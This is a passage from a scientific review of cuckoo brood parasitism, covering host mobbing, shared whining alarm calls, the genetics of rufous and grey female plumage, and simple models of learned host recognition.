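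The researchers tested this on the south coast of Finland, where cuckoos are common but the race that lays in reed warbler nests is absent. The warblers there face no risk of parasitism that could fall during the season, so mobbing should increase if pairs respond to the growing difficulty of replacing a brood. The team put a 3D-printed cuckoo at 120 nests in 2019 and 2020 and counted a pair as mobbing if it gave at least 20 rasps and bill snaps in five minutes. Pairs mobbed at 37 nests (31%). Neither the likelihood of mobbing nor the time pairs took to approach the cuckoo changed clearly over the season.

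Tolman and colleagues also reanalysed data from an Italian site where cuckoos laid in 16% of reed warbler nests. Pairs there mobbed a stuffed cuckoo at 81 of 103 nests (79%), again with no seasonal change. The risk of parasitism probably explains part of the difference between the countries, but the Italian researchers counted any rasp or bill snap as mobbing, a lower threshold that would have raised their figure. Tolman and colleagues did not compare the two sites statistically.

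These results do not show that individual warblers keep mobbing at the same level all season, because the Finnish team tested each pair only once a year and so compared early pairs with late ones. Early breeders tend to be older and more experienced, and may differ from late breeders in other ways that hide a change in individual behaviour. Even so, mobbing did not fall over the season at Wicken Fen or in Italy, which suggests that warblers do not lose their wariness within weeks when fewer cuckoos are laying.

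Finnish reed warblers also mobbed cuckoos more readily than they mobbed magpies, a common nest robber. Of the 57 pairs that saw both, 33% mobbed the cuckoo and 23% the magpie. Some may have learned about cuckoos elsewhere or from cuckoos that use other hosts, or they may have an inherited tendency to mob birds that look like cuckoos. They probably had few opportunities to learn from neighbours, because more than half the nests were over 40 metres from the next one, about as far as reed warblers can hear each other's alarm calls.

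Other hosts do adjust to the season. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* reports that wrens reacted much less to recordings of three cuckoo species outside the main breeding period, when the danger from cuckoos was low. They rarely approached the loudspeaker, but they still gave more alarm calls to the most dangerous species. Calling probably has fewer drawbacks than approaching, so it may be worth continuing when the risk is small.

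A quick increase in defence can also help. Campobello and Sealy found that the reed warblers whose rasping increased most after their first encounter with a dummy escaped parasitism more often than others. This is a correlation, so these pairs might also have been better at protecting their nests in other ways.

### When hosts keep a defence without cuckoos

Reed warblers reject foreign eggs less often in parts of Europe where cuckoos are rare. Thorogood and Davies found that rejection increased with parasitism across these populations at nearly the same rate as at Wicken Fen, although the studies used different methods. They had too few figures to compare mobbing in the same way. Even where cuckoos do not parasitise reed warblers, a few pairs still attack cuckoos or reject foreign eggs.

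Some other hosts reject nearly every foreign egg whether or not parasites are present. A host might keep a defence that has few drawbacks. Both defences have drawbacks for reed warblers, but a host that makes fewer mistakes, or faces less danger when it makes one, has less reason to stop defending itself.

Fairy-wrens do not risk mistaking a hawk for a bronze-cuckoo, and the females that knew cuckoos still gave the whining call after two years without any breeding at the site. Langmore and colleagues also pointed out that bronze-cuckoos lay in an area for only a few weeks before moving on, so a fairy-wren benefits from reacting as soon as one appears.

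Even so, the defence can disappear from most of a population within a few years. In the 2009–10 season, nearly half the nests at that site contained cuckoo eggs. By 2011, most of the females that Langmore and colleagues tested there had no known experience of cuckoos, and few of those gave the whining call. Many had joined the population too late to learn about cuckoos.

The defence could probably return quickly if the cuckoos returned. Male fairy-wrens usually stay on the territory where they hatched or move next door, so some groups may still have included older males that knew cuckoos. The young birds in Feeney and Langmore's experiment learned within hours from experienced members of their group. Thorogood and Davies expected that a few experienced reed warblers could likewise help revive the defence if cuckoos became more common.

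Occasional cuckoos do not seem to be enough to maintain the defence. Most fairy-wrens at the botanic garden near Canberra ignored the dummy cuckoo. Cuckoos had left fairy-wren nests there alone in 11 of 23 years, and even in the worst year cuckoo chicks hatched in fewer than 6% of nests.

Little is known about how quickly a defence spreads through a species that cuckoos have only recently begun to parasitise. An editorial by Yang, Peer and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution and Function of Acoustic and Visual Signals in Avian Brood Parasitism*, describes experiments on the red wattlebird, an Australian songbird. The Pacific koel, a cuckoo, has laid its eggs in wattlebird nests for a relatively short time. The wattlebirds rarely rejected foreign eggs, but they were aggressive towards dummy koels where parasitism was more common. Mobbing may therefore develop sooner than egg rejection, although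 a comparison between places cannot show how long either takes.

### A warning call that many species share

Fairy-wrens give their whining call almost exclusively to cuckoos, but Langmore and colleagues doubted that it meant "cuckoo", because fairy-wrens make similar sounds when people catch them in nets. The researchers thought the call might instead summon help. Fairy-wrens usually gave it at the start of a trial and then switched to ordinary alarm calls. The helpers in a group came close to the cuckoo only in trials where another bird had whined.

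In *Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds*, Feeney, Kennerley and colleagues (2025) reported similar calls in many other hosts. They compared calls that 26 species gave to brood parasites with the alarm calls the same species gave to predators on the ground. For each call, they took 43 measurements of features such as pitch, length and how the energy was spread across frequencies.

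To test whether different species' calls to parasites sounded alike, the researchers trained a statistical classifier on three species already known for such calls, then used it to sort the calls of the other 23. It classed most calls to parasites as whining in 22 of those species, but none in the yellow warbler, which has a different call for cowbirds.

A whining sound is a useful warning about cuckoos only if the same species does not also use it for predators. Feeney and colleagues therefore compared each species' calls to brood parasites with its calls to predators. The calls were distinct in 21 species, whose last common ancestor lived about 53 million years ago, but did not differ clearly in four others, including great reed warblers and Oriental reed warblers. Yang and colleagues describe a separate study of Oriental reed warblers that also found no specific information about brood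 parasites in their alarm calls. Feeney and colleagues did not include recordings of the reed warbler, but earlier experiments had found that it uses the same calls for cuckoos as for other intruders.

Species that breed in cooperative groups were not clearly more likely to whine, so cooperation within groups may not explain why so many species use similar calls. The calls may instead help different host species warn one another. To test this, Feeney and colleagues combined their recordings with earlier studies and mapped which parasites and hosts occurred together. For each area, they divided the number of known parasite–host pairings by the number of species. The result is higher where species have more pairings on average.

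Only 2 of 24 species whined where this figure was below the world median, compared with 20 of 26 where it was above. The link remained after the researchers accounted for how closely the species were related, which matters because nine of the recorded species were leaf warblers and may have inherited the call from a shared ancestor. The result is consistent with cooperation between species, but it does not show that cooperation caused the call to evolve. The map also counted a parasite-host pairing wherever the two species' ranges overlapped, even if nobody had recorded it in that area.

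### How other birds respond to the call

Feeney and colleagues then tested the call in the field in Australia, where they presented dummies to 17 groups each of superb fairy-wrens and white-browed scrubwrens, another cuckoo host. The dummies included a cuckoo, a falcon, a snake and a harmless honeyeater. In five minutes, fairy-wrens gave an average of 459 whining calls to the cuckoo and no more than 51 to any other dummy. Scrubwrens gave 214 to the cuckoo and no more than 8 to the others. More birds of other species also came near the cuckoo than near the other dummies, almost ten on average in the scrubwren trials.

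Those birds might have come because they saw the cuckoo, so the researchers also played 30 seconds of calls from a loudspeaker with no dummy present. Whining attracted more birds than ordinary alarm calls did, both of the caller's species and of others. Fairy-wrens and scrubwrens mostly came within two metres when they heard whining, but when they heard ordinary alarm calls, about as many stayed two to five metres away as came closer. Whining thus seems to bring birds close enough to attack, while ordinary alarm calls leave them more cautious.

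In another experiment, the team played whining calls from Australia and China to two host species in each country. The birds responded about equally to calls from their own species, another local species and a species on the other continent. They responded less to a harmless bird's call. They cannot have learned the foreign calls individually. Feeney and colleagues concluded that birds are born with the response to whining but have to learn to give the call when they see a brood parasite.

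The evidence suggests but does not prove that the response is inborn. Adult birds in Australia and China could have learned to respond to local whining calls and then generalised to similar foreign ones. A test in Illinois avoids this problem, because no species there is known to whine at brood parasites. When researchers played fairy-wren whining in 14 yellow warbler territories, it attracted about as many birds of other species as a yellow warbler's ordinary alarm call did. But the number of yellow warblers that came did not differ detectably between any of the recordings, including a wood thrush's harmless song. The birds of other species may have recognised whining as a general sign of distress. Tests on young birds reared without hearing such calls would show more clearly whether the response is inborn.

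The evidence that birds learn when to use the call comes mainly from superb fairy-wrens. The other species gave similar calls to parasites, but recordings of adults cannot show how they came to do so. Feeney and colleagues suggested that whining developed from the distress calls of captured birds. That would explain why the two calls are similar, which had made Langmore and colleagues doubt what whining meant.

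### A warning without a description

A whining call can alert other birds to a nearby brood parasite, but there is no evidence that it indicates the parasite's colour. Feeney and colleagues did not test different colour morphs. A bird that hears the call still has to see the intruder to learn what it looks like.

Such a call could either protect a rare morph or expose it. If no bird recognises a rufous cuckoo, none will give the call and none will learn from it. But if one does, its call may attract many others, which can then see the unfamiliar colour. This is more likely if several species understand the call, because a bird of any of those species could be the first to recognise the cuckoo. The birds that come might then become more aggressive towards that colour only, as reed warblers did in the English experiments with grey and rufous dummies after coming to their neighbours' alarm.

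Species can share warnings even if their calls sound different. In an experiment described by Yang and colleagues, red-winged blackbirds, which are also hosts of the brown-headed cowbird, adjusted their nest defence in response to yellow warblers' calls about cowbirds. But Marton and colleagues found that great reed warblers' alarm calls attracted female cuckoos, so a louder warning may reach more hosts and also help a cuckoo find a nest.

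## Films and genes as tests of why two morphs persist

Host learning can keep two cuckoo morphs in a population only if the rarer morph leaves more young because hosts fail to recognise it. Thorogood and Davies showed in 2012 that reed warblers become more aggressive only towards the colour their neighbours have mobbed, but experiments with dummy cuckoos cannot show whether a live rufous female gets more eggs into nests. Films of wild cuckoos come closer to testing this. Genetic comparisons show how daughters inherit their colour and how long the two colours have coexisted.

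### Wild cuckoos on film

For *Host nest defence does not act as selective agent against plumage polymorphism*, Marcel Honza and his colleagues filmed great reed warbler nests at fishponds in the Czech Republic from 2020 to 2022. They put one camera less than a metre from each nest and another on a tripod 4 to 10 metres away, and hid both with green cloth and reed stems. At most nests they filmed from the day the owners finished building until the end of laying. For each cuckoo that approached, they noted her colour, whether the owners were present, whether they struck her and whether she touched the nest. They counted a visit as successful if she touched the nest, whether she then laid, took eggs or only looked.

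Under hawk mimicry, grey plumage frightens hosts, so warblers should attack grey females less. Under the rare-morph advantage, hosts fail to recognise the rarer colour, so they should attack rufous females less, and rufous females should reach more nests. But the two morphs did not differ significantly in how often they reached the nest, and warblers that were present were about equally likely to strike either one.

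When the owners were away, cuckoos reached the nest on all 29 visits, so colour can make little difference to access unless a warbler is at home. A rufous female might still benefit if she more often arrived without the owners noticing, but Honza and his colleagues found that rufous females did not make up a larger share of the visitors to unattended nests. This finding reveals little about recognition, because the owners' absence probably depends more on their feeding trips and the cuckoo's timing than on her colour. The comparison of attacks is more useful, because a warbler that was at home and did not recognise a rufous female would leave her alone.

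That comparison has a weakness that Trnka and Grim criticised in Honza's 2006 experiment with dummies, because the team again recorded whether the owners attacked but not how many times. At some nests, reeds also blocked the more distant camera's view, so the researchers had to rely on the near one, which would miss a cuckoo that the owners drove off before she came close.

Equal success also does not rule out a rare-morph advantage. If such an advantage has already brought the two colours into balance, grey and rufous females should leave about the same number of young. The morphs could also do equally well if grey females benefit from looking like hawks and rufous females benefit as much from being rare. This is less likely with great reed warblers, which showed little fear of a stuffed sparrowhawk in Slovakia. A stronger test would compare the morphs' success across sites or years with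 different proportions of rufous females. If rarity helps, rufous females should do better than grey ones when they are scarce and worse when they are common.

### How large a difference the films could have missed

A study can easily miss a difference between two morphs when one of them is rare. The abstract of the Czech study gives neither the number of visits by each morph nor a margin of error, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose the cameras had recorded 100 visits to nests with owners present, 10 of them by rufous females, in line with an earlier estimate of the rufous share at a Czech site. Suppose grey females reached the nest on 72 of their 90 visits, or 80%. If rufous females succeeded on 8 of 10, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Even if they had succeeded on all 10, the difference would not be statistically significant, because chance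 alone would produce a result like that about 12% of the time.

An earlier set of films helps show how much a cuckoo could gain from a disguise at these nests. *Fast and furious* recorded 168 cases of parasitism at 102 great reed warbler nests. The owners saw the cuckoo in 104 cases and attacked her in 91. According to the abstract, cuckoos avoided mobbing in 62% of cases, but the counts show that they escaped attack in only 77, or 46%. The 62% looks like the share of cases in which the owners did see the cuckoo (104 of 168).

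The attacks prevented parasitism in only 11 further cases, and then only temporarily, so cuckoos succeeded on 168 of 179 attempts (94%). A female that the warblers never attacked could at best succeed every time, which is about 6.5% more often.

A gain of that size would be hard to detect but large enough to matter in evolution. Researchers would need about 125 filmed visits by each morph to reliably tell a success rate of 94% from one of 100%. Yet if rufous females left 6.5% more daughters than grey females in every generation, the ratio of rufous to grey would double in 11 generations, or about 30 years at the generation time of 2.76 years that geneticists have assumed for cuckoos.

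Host attacks can also harm a cuckoo in ways other than keeping her from the nest. Cuckoos under attack laid faster and left at once, whereas others often lingered. In 9 of 82 attacks, the cuckoo dropped the host egg she was trying to remove, and it stayed in the nest. This probably matters little, because the cuckoo chick would later push it out. Injury could matter much more. In the fatal attack that Zhao and colleagues filmed, four to six Oriental reed warblers attacked the cuckoo, and she laid her egg outside the nest before she died. If one attack in a hundred were fatal, a female that laid eight eggs in a season and was attacked at just over half the nests would have about a 4% chance of being killed. A disguise that reduced this danger could be valuable even if it did not help her reach the nest more often.

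### Whether the result applies to reed warblers

The Czech films are compatible with the English experiment with grey and rufous dummies. Thorogood and Davies chose which colour of dummy each pair saw its neighbours mob, whereas Honza and his colleagues filmed whatever happened and did not know what the nest owners had seen before. The two host species also differ in how readily they attack. In the earlier films, great reed warblers attacked 88% of the cuckoos they saw, so a neighbour's warning could hardly make them attack more often. Reed warblers are more hesitant, and only about half the pairs in one English study mobbed a dummy, so a warning could have more effect on them.

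Defence also seems to work better for reed warblers. Noisier pairs escaped parasitism more often in Campobello and Sealy's study of reed warblers, but less often in Marton and colleagues' study of great reed warblers. If mobbing keeps cuckoos out of reed warbler nests but rarely out of great reed warbler nests, a cuckoo gains more by going unrecognised by reed warblers.

Even so, the films make it harder to believe that host learning explains the two morphs in general. Rufous females are common at the Hungarian and Slovak sites, where cuckoos use great reed warblers, and very rare in England, where reed warblers learn about each colour separately. The rufous morph is therefore most successful with a host that attacks nearly every cuckoo it sees but seldom stops one. Cuckoos at those sites may once have relied on more timid hosts, or rufous females may have a small advantage that the cameras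 missed, but these are only possibilities at present. The most informative films would come from reed warbler nests at a site with plenty of cuckoos of both colours. Wicken Fen has too few rufous females.

### A colour that daughters inherit from their mothers

A rare-morph advantage can maintain two colours only if daughters tend to inherit their mother's colour. Merondun, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and genetic architecture of sex-limited polymorphism in cuckoos*, found that they do, and located the colour difference on the W chromosome, which only females carry. Male birds have two Z chromosomes and females have one Z and one W, so a mother passes her W to all her daughters and none of her sons.

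The team sequenced the genomes of 22 female cuckoos from Apaj in Hungary, 14 grey and 8 rufous. All the cuckoos there use the great reed warbler as their host, so differences in host could not explain genetic differences between the morphs. Of about 5.5 million variable positions in the DNA, 13,042 differed consistently between grey and rufous birds, and 99.8% of these were on the W chromosome. A standard measure of genetic difference, which runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for completely separate ones, averaged 0.63 on the W and 0.01 on ordinary chromosomes.

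Grey and rufous females thus belong to one interbreeding population but to separate lines of mothers and daughters. The W chromosome does not exchange segments with a partner as most chromosomes do, so a female inherits it as one block. This is why so many positions differ between the morphs and why the researchers could not say which position causes the colour.

The W chromosome probably isn't needed to make rufous feathers, because young cuckoos of both sexes can be rufous. It may instead determine whether a female stays rufous as an adult, which would fit Trnka and colleagues' suggestion that rufous females have kept their juvenile colour. Merondun and colleagues also found that grey feathers and the dark bands of rufous feathers contained eumelanin, a brown-to-black pigment, while the light bands were rich in pheomelanin, which is reddish.

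Females inherit the W from their mothers, and chicks of both sexes inherit their mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes, from their mothers alone. If researchers can find reliable markers of the rufous line in that DNA, they could use a chick's DNA to tell whether its mother was grey or rufous without seeing her. Counting the young each morph produces with each host would then test the rare-morph advantage more directly than filming visits does.

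### Two lineages older than the species

The oriental cuckoo (*Cuculus optatus*), a close relative of the common cuckoo, also has grey males and both grey and rufous females. Merondun and colleagues compared 14 of its females with common cuckoos from Hungary and elsewhere. The birds grouped by species on their ordinary chromosomes but by colour on the W chromosome. A rufous common cuckoo's W was therefore more like a rufous oriental cuckoo's than a grey female common cuckoo's.

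The simplest explanation is that the two kinds of W already existed in the common ancestor of the two species. From the ordinary chromosomes, the researchers estimated that the species separated 132,000 to 145,000 years ago. The difference between the two colours on the W was 7.46 to 10.7 times as large as the difference between the two species there. Multiplying the lower figures together, and then the higher ones, gives the age of the split between the grey and rufous lineages:

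132,000 × 7.46 ≈ 985,000 years

145,000 × 10.7 ≈ 1,550,000 years

One lineage should normally have replaced the other over such a long time, because lines of descent end by chance when females leave no daughters. This should happen especially quickly on the W, since a breeding pair carries four copies of an ordinary chromosome but only one W. The researchers checked 173,231 stretches of the ordinary chromosomes to see whether chance had produced the same grouping by colour there. It was not the main pattern in any of them.

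Interbreeding after the species separated could also have carried a rufous W chromosome from one to the other, but Merondun and colleagues found little sign of this. The ordinary chromosomes showed almost no trace of recent exchange. A W that had recently arrived and spread should show little variation, yet rufous W chromosomes were about as varied as grey ones in the common cuckoo and more varied in the oriental cuckoo. The researchers could not rule out some interbreeding between neighbouring populations in the distant past.

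They concluded that balancing selection, which is natural selection that keeps two or more inherited forms in a population, was likely. A rare-morph advantage is one kind. They also cited a statistic called Tajima's *D*, which is high when many genetic variants are moderately common and low when most are rare. It was 1.34 on the common cuckoo's W and −0.70 on its ordinary chromosomes. Two old lineages maintained by selection would produce a high value on the W, but any sample with plenty of birds from both lineages tends to produce one, whatever has kept them in the population. The survival of both lineages in both species is more persuasive evidence.

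Balancing selection could have several causes. Rufous females might benefit because hosts fail to recognise them or because males leave them alone, and both benefits would leave the same pattern in the genes. The benefit might also come from a trait other than colour. A female inherits her W chromosome and mitochondrial DNA together, so selection on any trait that depends on either would preserve the colours too. Merondun and colleagues note that cuckoos' egg colours, which match those of particular hosts, also seem to be inherited from the mother and maintained by balancing selection. In the Hungarian birds, plumage was not associated with host, but it could be linked to something that nobody has measured.

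The genetic evidence also covers a much larger scale than the field experiments. It indicates that both colours survived somewhere within each species for a very long time, but it does not show that any one population kept both. Cuckoos in one region could lose the rufous morph and regain it when rufous females arrived from elsewhere.

### Harassment by males

Male cuckoos, like hosts, could give a rare female colour an advantage. A male does not help to raise young, so he can spend the whole season looking for mates. A female needs far fewer matings, and being chased takes time she could spend feeding or watching nests, and may injure her. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Common cuckoo females may escape male sexual harassment by color polymorphism* that rufous females are harassed less because they look like juveniles, which are too young to mate.

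They argued that males might affect the evolution of female colour more strongly than hosts do, because males chase every female but hosts are often away when a cuckoo lays. But great reed warblers see most of the cuckoos that lay in their nests. A better argument from the films is that being seen at these nests seldom stops a cuckoo from laying, which leaves more scope for other influences on female colour.

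Lee and colleagues tested male cuckoos on the Korean island of Jeju between 2015 and 2017. They set up two T-shaped perches five metres high and five metres apart, put a grey 3D-printed female on one and a rufous female on the other, and played female calls from a loudspeaker between them. Once a male had responded, they watched him for 20 minutes. In seven control trials with a grey cuckoo and a dove, males always went to the cuckoo first and tried to mate only with it.

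In the main experiment, 33 males visited the grey decoy 185 times and the rufous one 192 times. They did not clearly prefer either colour for their first visit or first mating attempt, but they made almost twice as many mating attempts in total on the grey decoy (*p* = 0.036). Males therefore seem to recognise rufous females as mates but pursue them less persistently.

This evidence is modest. The researchers compared the colours on four measures and found a significant difference on one. If colour made no difference and the four measures were independent, at least one would still show a significant difference by chance about 19% of the time at the usual 0.05 threshold. The decoys also could not flee or resist, and the loudspeaker called far more often than a real female does. Most importantly, nobody has measured how much harassment reduces the number of eggs a female lays, which Lee and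 colleagues acknowledged would be very difficult in the field.

Males may hold back either because a rufous female looks like a juvenile or because they have learned to court the common colour. The rufous decoy looked like a juvenile, but it was also unfamiliar, because almost all females on Jeju are grey. Lee and colleagues favoured the first explanation but thought both might be true.

The rarer colour would automatically have an advantage only if males learned to recognise whichever colour they met most, much as reed warbler hosts do. If males instead always found juvenile-looking birds less attractive, rufous females would have the same benefit however common they were. One colour should then replace the other in each place, depending on whether less harassment outweighed any drawback of looking young. A lasting mixture at a site such as Apaj would then need a further explanation, such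 as a steady arrival of females from other areas.

Lee and colleagues suggested repeating the test where rufous females are more common. If males learn, they should pursue both colours about equally there, but if they avoid females that look juvenile, they should still prefer grey. Moskát's team worked at such a site, around Apaj, where about 60% of females are rufous. Whenever the team heard a female call nearby, they put out a grey cuckoo, a rufous cuckoo or a dove, played matching calls for two minutes and watched for another two.

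| Decoy | Trials | Trials in which males responded | Trials in which females responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufous cuckoo | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Grey cuckoo | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Collared dove | 17 | 5 | 4 |

Neither males nor females distinguished between the colours. Learning by males would explain this, but the test could not exclude a fixed preference for grey. Males in Korea had also visited both colours equally and differed only in how often they tried to mate with each, and no male in Hungary tried to mate with a decoy. The Hungarian trials may have been too short for that, as they lasted 4 minutes compared with 20 in Korea. Sound probably also mattered more than colour. The cuckoos usually called before they came closer to look, and they responded no more strongly than in an earlier experiment at the same site that used calls without a decoy.

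The Hungarian experiment also tested whether colour affects aggression between females, which compete for host nests. If females attack intruders of the rarer colour less, a rufous female could lay more safely in another female's area. Females at Apaj responded similarly to both colours, as Moskát and colleagues had expected where neither colour is rare. The idea has to be tested where rufous females are scarce, but in Korea only four females came to the decoys.

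Moskát and colleagues suggested that rufous females may instead have an advantage at dusk, when hosts may find them harder to see. Cuckoos often lay late in the day, and at Apaj some lay around sunset. The Czech team accounted for the hour of each visit when comparing the morphs, but that does not test whether rufous females do better only in poor light. Existing films might be enough to answer this.

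### Why rufous females are still rare in England

A rare-morph advantage should favour rufous females most when they are scarce, and they were about 1% of the cuckoos at Wicken Fen. Trnka and Grim asked why rufous numbers were not increasing, and found no evidence that the proportions of the two morphs had changed over 10 to 20 years, either there or in the Czech Republic.

Rufous females could be increasing without observers detecting it. The English estimate rests on only two rufous females among an estimated 200 over 20 years. If these were independent observations, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, but the range is wider because the same females often return. If rufous females left 10% more daughters than grey ones in each generation, their share would take about seven generations, or 20 years, to rise from 1% to 2%. Observers who had seen two rufous females in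 one 20-year period might then see four in the next, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

It is harder to explain why rufous females were so rare at first. At the same rate, they would go from 1% to half the population in about 48 generations, or just over 130 years. The rise would be slower if their advantage shrank as they became more common, but centuries of such an advantage should still have produced far more of them than there were at the start.

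The decline in mobbing that Thorogood and Davies recorded at Wicken Fen could explain why rufous females have not increased recently, but not why they were already rare in the 1980s, when nearly every pair mobbed cuckoos and an unfamiliar colour should have helped most.

Trnka and Grim suggested that local birds of prey might affect how common each morph is. Where sparrowhawks are common, as at Wicken Fen, rufous females would have to gain more from being rare than they lose by not looking like a hawk. The four sites with experiments on both morphs fit this idea. Rufous females made up 1% and 10% of the total at the two sites with sparrowhawks, and 40% and 60% at the two without. With only four sites, this split would arise by chance one time in six. The idea is also weaker for great reed warblers, because the Czech films did not show that grey plumage protects a cuckoo from them.

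Looking young might have drawbacks. Lee and colleagues proposed that rufous females may lose host nests to grey ones, so that looking young is worthwhile only where males harass females severely. Rufous females would then be rare wherever harassment is mild, which could explain large differences between regions. Harassment might be worse where cuckoos are numerous, where males outnumber females or where open country makes females easier to chase. However, nobody has shown that grey females dominate rufous ones or compared harassment between England and Hungary.

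Trnka and Grim warned that morph ratios may lag behind changes in selection. If so, rufous females may be rare in England because of disadvantages that no longer exist. Old specimens could help test this, since Merondun and colleagues have read DNA from museum birds. But collectors may have sought out unusual colours, which would make rufous females look more common in the past than they were.

Finally, rufous females may be rare by chance. Moskát and colleagues pointed out that when selection is weak, chance events, such as which birds colonise an area, can determine the mix of colours. Inheritance through the W chromosome makes an area more likely to lose the rufous colour, because neither males nor grey females can carry the rufous W. Once the last rufous female dies without daughters, the colour is gone until another rufous female arrives. Suppose rufous females leave an average of 1.1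 breeding daughters each, compared with 1 for grey females, and the number varies at random. A newly arrived rufous female then has a 33% chance of leaving no breeding daughters, and her line has about an 82% chance of eventually dying out. Rufous females could therefore have a real advantage in England and still fail to become established for a long time. This explanation requires that they seldom arrive from elsewhere, and nobody has measured how often they do.

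## Models of learned recognition and changing disguise

Field studies have not settled whether host learning maintains both cuckoo colours. Simple mathematical models cannot settle it either, but they can show how strong the learning would have to be. They can also cover a human swindler who, unlike any cuckoo, can switch disguises whenever one stops working. The term "exploiter" here means any party that gains by deceiving another, whether cuckoo or swindler.

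### How strong learning must be to keep two colours

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. Suppose that a share *f* of female cuckoos are grey and the rest are rufous, and that hosts learn to recognise each colour in proportion to how common it is. Let *k* be the strength of learned defence, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (no cuckoo of a fully familiar colour succeeds). Let *b* now stand for the success of rufous females relative to grey ones against hosts that have learned nothing. Then

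grey success = 1 − *kf*

rufous success = *b*(1 − *k*(1 − *f*)).

Take *b* = 0.8, so that rufous females start with a handicap, perhaps because they do not look like hawks. If *k* = 0.6 and 99% of females are grey, grey success is 0.41 and rufous success is 0.80. Rufous females then leave almost twice as many daughters as grey ones, so their share rises. The two colours do equally well when

*f* = (1 − *b* + *bk*) ÷ (*k*(1 + *b*)) = 0.68 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.63.

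This mix is stable. If grey females rise above 63%, rufous ones do better, and if they fall below it, grey ones do better.

With *k* = 0.1, grey success never falls below 0.9 and rufous success never rises above 0.8, so the rufous morph disappears. It can persist only if *k* is greater than 1 − *b*, which is 0.2 in this example. Learned defence must reduce the common colour's success by more than poorer disguise reduces the rare colour's.

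Where cuckoos are scarce, *k* should be low, so a general decline in cuckoos could remove the rufous morph even if hosts never became better at recognising it. The example also suggests that a very small rufous share, like the 1% in England, is unlikely to be a stable balance. With *b* = 0.8, a lasting share of 1% to 5% requires *k* to fall within the narrow range of about 0.204 to 0.220. A rufous majority, as in Hungary, requires *b* to be above 1 in this example. With *k* = 0.6, *b* would have to be about 1.19 for 60% of females to be rufous. It could be that high where hosts attack anything that looks like a hawk.

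A model with two distinct types suits cuckoos reasonably well, because Merondun and colleagues found that daughters inherit their mother's colour. But the example leaves out harassment by males, the chance loss of a rare colour and the arrival of females from elsewhere, and it treats all hosts as one population.

Learning in the example also depends only on the proportions of the two colours, not on how many cuckoos a host meets. To see how that number might matter, suppose that 90% of cuckoos are grey and that a warbler learns a colour by seeing one cuckoo of that colour being mobbed. If it sees such mobbings at random, and *n* of them on average, the chance that it has learned the colour is 1 − e^(−*n*).

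| Average number of mobbings seen, both colours together | Hosts that know grey | Hosts that know rufous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 59% | 10% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

On these assumptions, cuckoos of the rare colour gain most where cuckoos are moderately common, because hosts that meet few cuckoos recognise neither colour and hosts that meet a great many recognise both.

Hosts may also apply part of what they learn about one colour to the other. If they carried over half of it, the stable mix in the first example would move from 63% to 70% grey. Rufous females would disappear only if hosts carried over more than 83% of it. A rare-morph advantage can therefore persist even when hosts generalise a good deal, provided learned defence is strong.

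In the example, *k* stays constant while the proportions of the two colours change. Trnka and Grim recommended theoretical work on how host behaviour and these proportions change together over time.

### Jays hunting digital moths

In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey* (2002), Bond and Kamil tested whether predators that concentrate on the common form of their prey can make the prey more varied. Four captive blue jays searched computer screens for "digital moths", small grey triangles on a speckled background. A jay that pecked at a moth got a food pellet. Half the screens had no moth, and on those the jay had to peck a green circle to move on.

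Each population contained 200 moths, and a string of digital genes determined each moth's pattern. One of the jays hunted each moth once. At the end of each day, a computer program bred the next generation from pairs of parents, with occasional mutations. A moth that the jays had missed was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average moth they had found. Bond and Kamil ran this process three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time.

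The moths became harder to see (an index of camouflage rose from 0.47 to 0.60) and their patterns became more varied (an index of diversity rose from 0.27 to 0.53). Mutation alone could have produced some of this variety, so the researchers also simulated populations without jays. In some, moths bred at random, and in others a moth's chance of breeding depended on how well it matched the background but not on how unusual it was.

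Selection for camouflage alone produced moths that were even harder to see than those hunted by jays. But all three populations hunted by jays were more varied than this control, and two of them were also more varied than the moths that bred at random. The extra variety therefore seems to come from how the jays searched, not just from the benefit of being hard to see.

The individual trials support this explanation. Jays were worse at finding a well-camouflaged moth if it differed from the last one they had found, but this difference had no clear effect when moths were easier to see. Biologists call such a focus on recently found prey a searching image. This focus may also explain why the jays' accuracy rose and fell about every ten generations. They would become good at finding one kind of moth, that kind would become scarce, and they would have to learn another.

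However, a searching image is a temporary focus of attention that helps a predator find hidden food, whereas a warbler that tolerates a rufous cuckoo on the rim of its nest presumably sees the bird but does not treat it as an enemy. The jays also learned alone, and their moths varied continuously instead of falling into two distinct morphs. The same four jays hunted all three populations and became more accurate from one to the next, so the three runs were not fully independent. The experiment is good evidence that a focus on familiar forms can create variety, but it tests a different kind of learning from that of reed warblers.

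Rarity can protect several disguises at once only if none is far better than the rest. Bond and Kamil described an earlier experiment in which three fixed moth patterns persisted together. When they added a fourth that was about as hard to find, all four persisted. But another new pattern was so hard to find that it drove the others extinct. The same would happen in the cuckoo example if *b* were above 2.5 when *k* = 0.6, because rufous females would then do better than grey ones even if nearly every female were rufous.

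### When learning favours the common form

Learning from others can also make animals less varied. Many poisonous insects have bright colours that warn predators, and they benefit when predators recognise them. It is hard to explain how such colours first evolved, because a rare, bright insect is easy to find, and predators that have not yet learned what it tastes like will eat it.

Thorogood, Kokko and Mappes (2018), in *Social transmission of avoidance among predators facilitates the spread of novel prey*, tested whether predators that watch one another could solve this problem. They covered an aviary floor with paper printed with small crosses and scattered paper packets of almond over it. Packets marked with a cross were hard to see and tasted good, while those marked with a square were about three times as visible and tasted bitter.

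Before the first trial, 15 great tits watched a video of another tit opening a square packet, tasting the almond and wiping its beak vigorously. Another 15 watched a video of packets without a bird. Each tit could then open 12 of 48 packets on each of three days. Watching one disgusted reaction reduced the risk to the square packets by 32.1%, and the tits that had seen it still took fewer squares than the others on the second and third days.

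The control video showed no bird, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the disgust from the effect of seeing another tit. Thorogood and colleagues left the bird out because a bird that ignored the packets might also have influenced the watchers. In a preliminary test, they found that after seeing a disgusted reaction, tits fed from a cup they liked less, which suggests that the reaction itself mattered. Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues later reported from a field experiment with blue tits and great tits that social learning can also change how selection acts on prey (*Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure on novel prey*, 2021).

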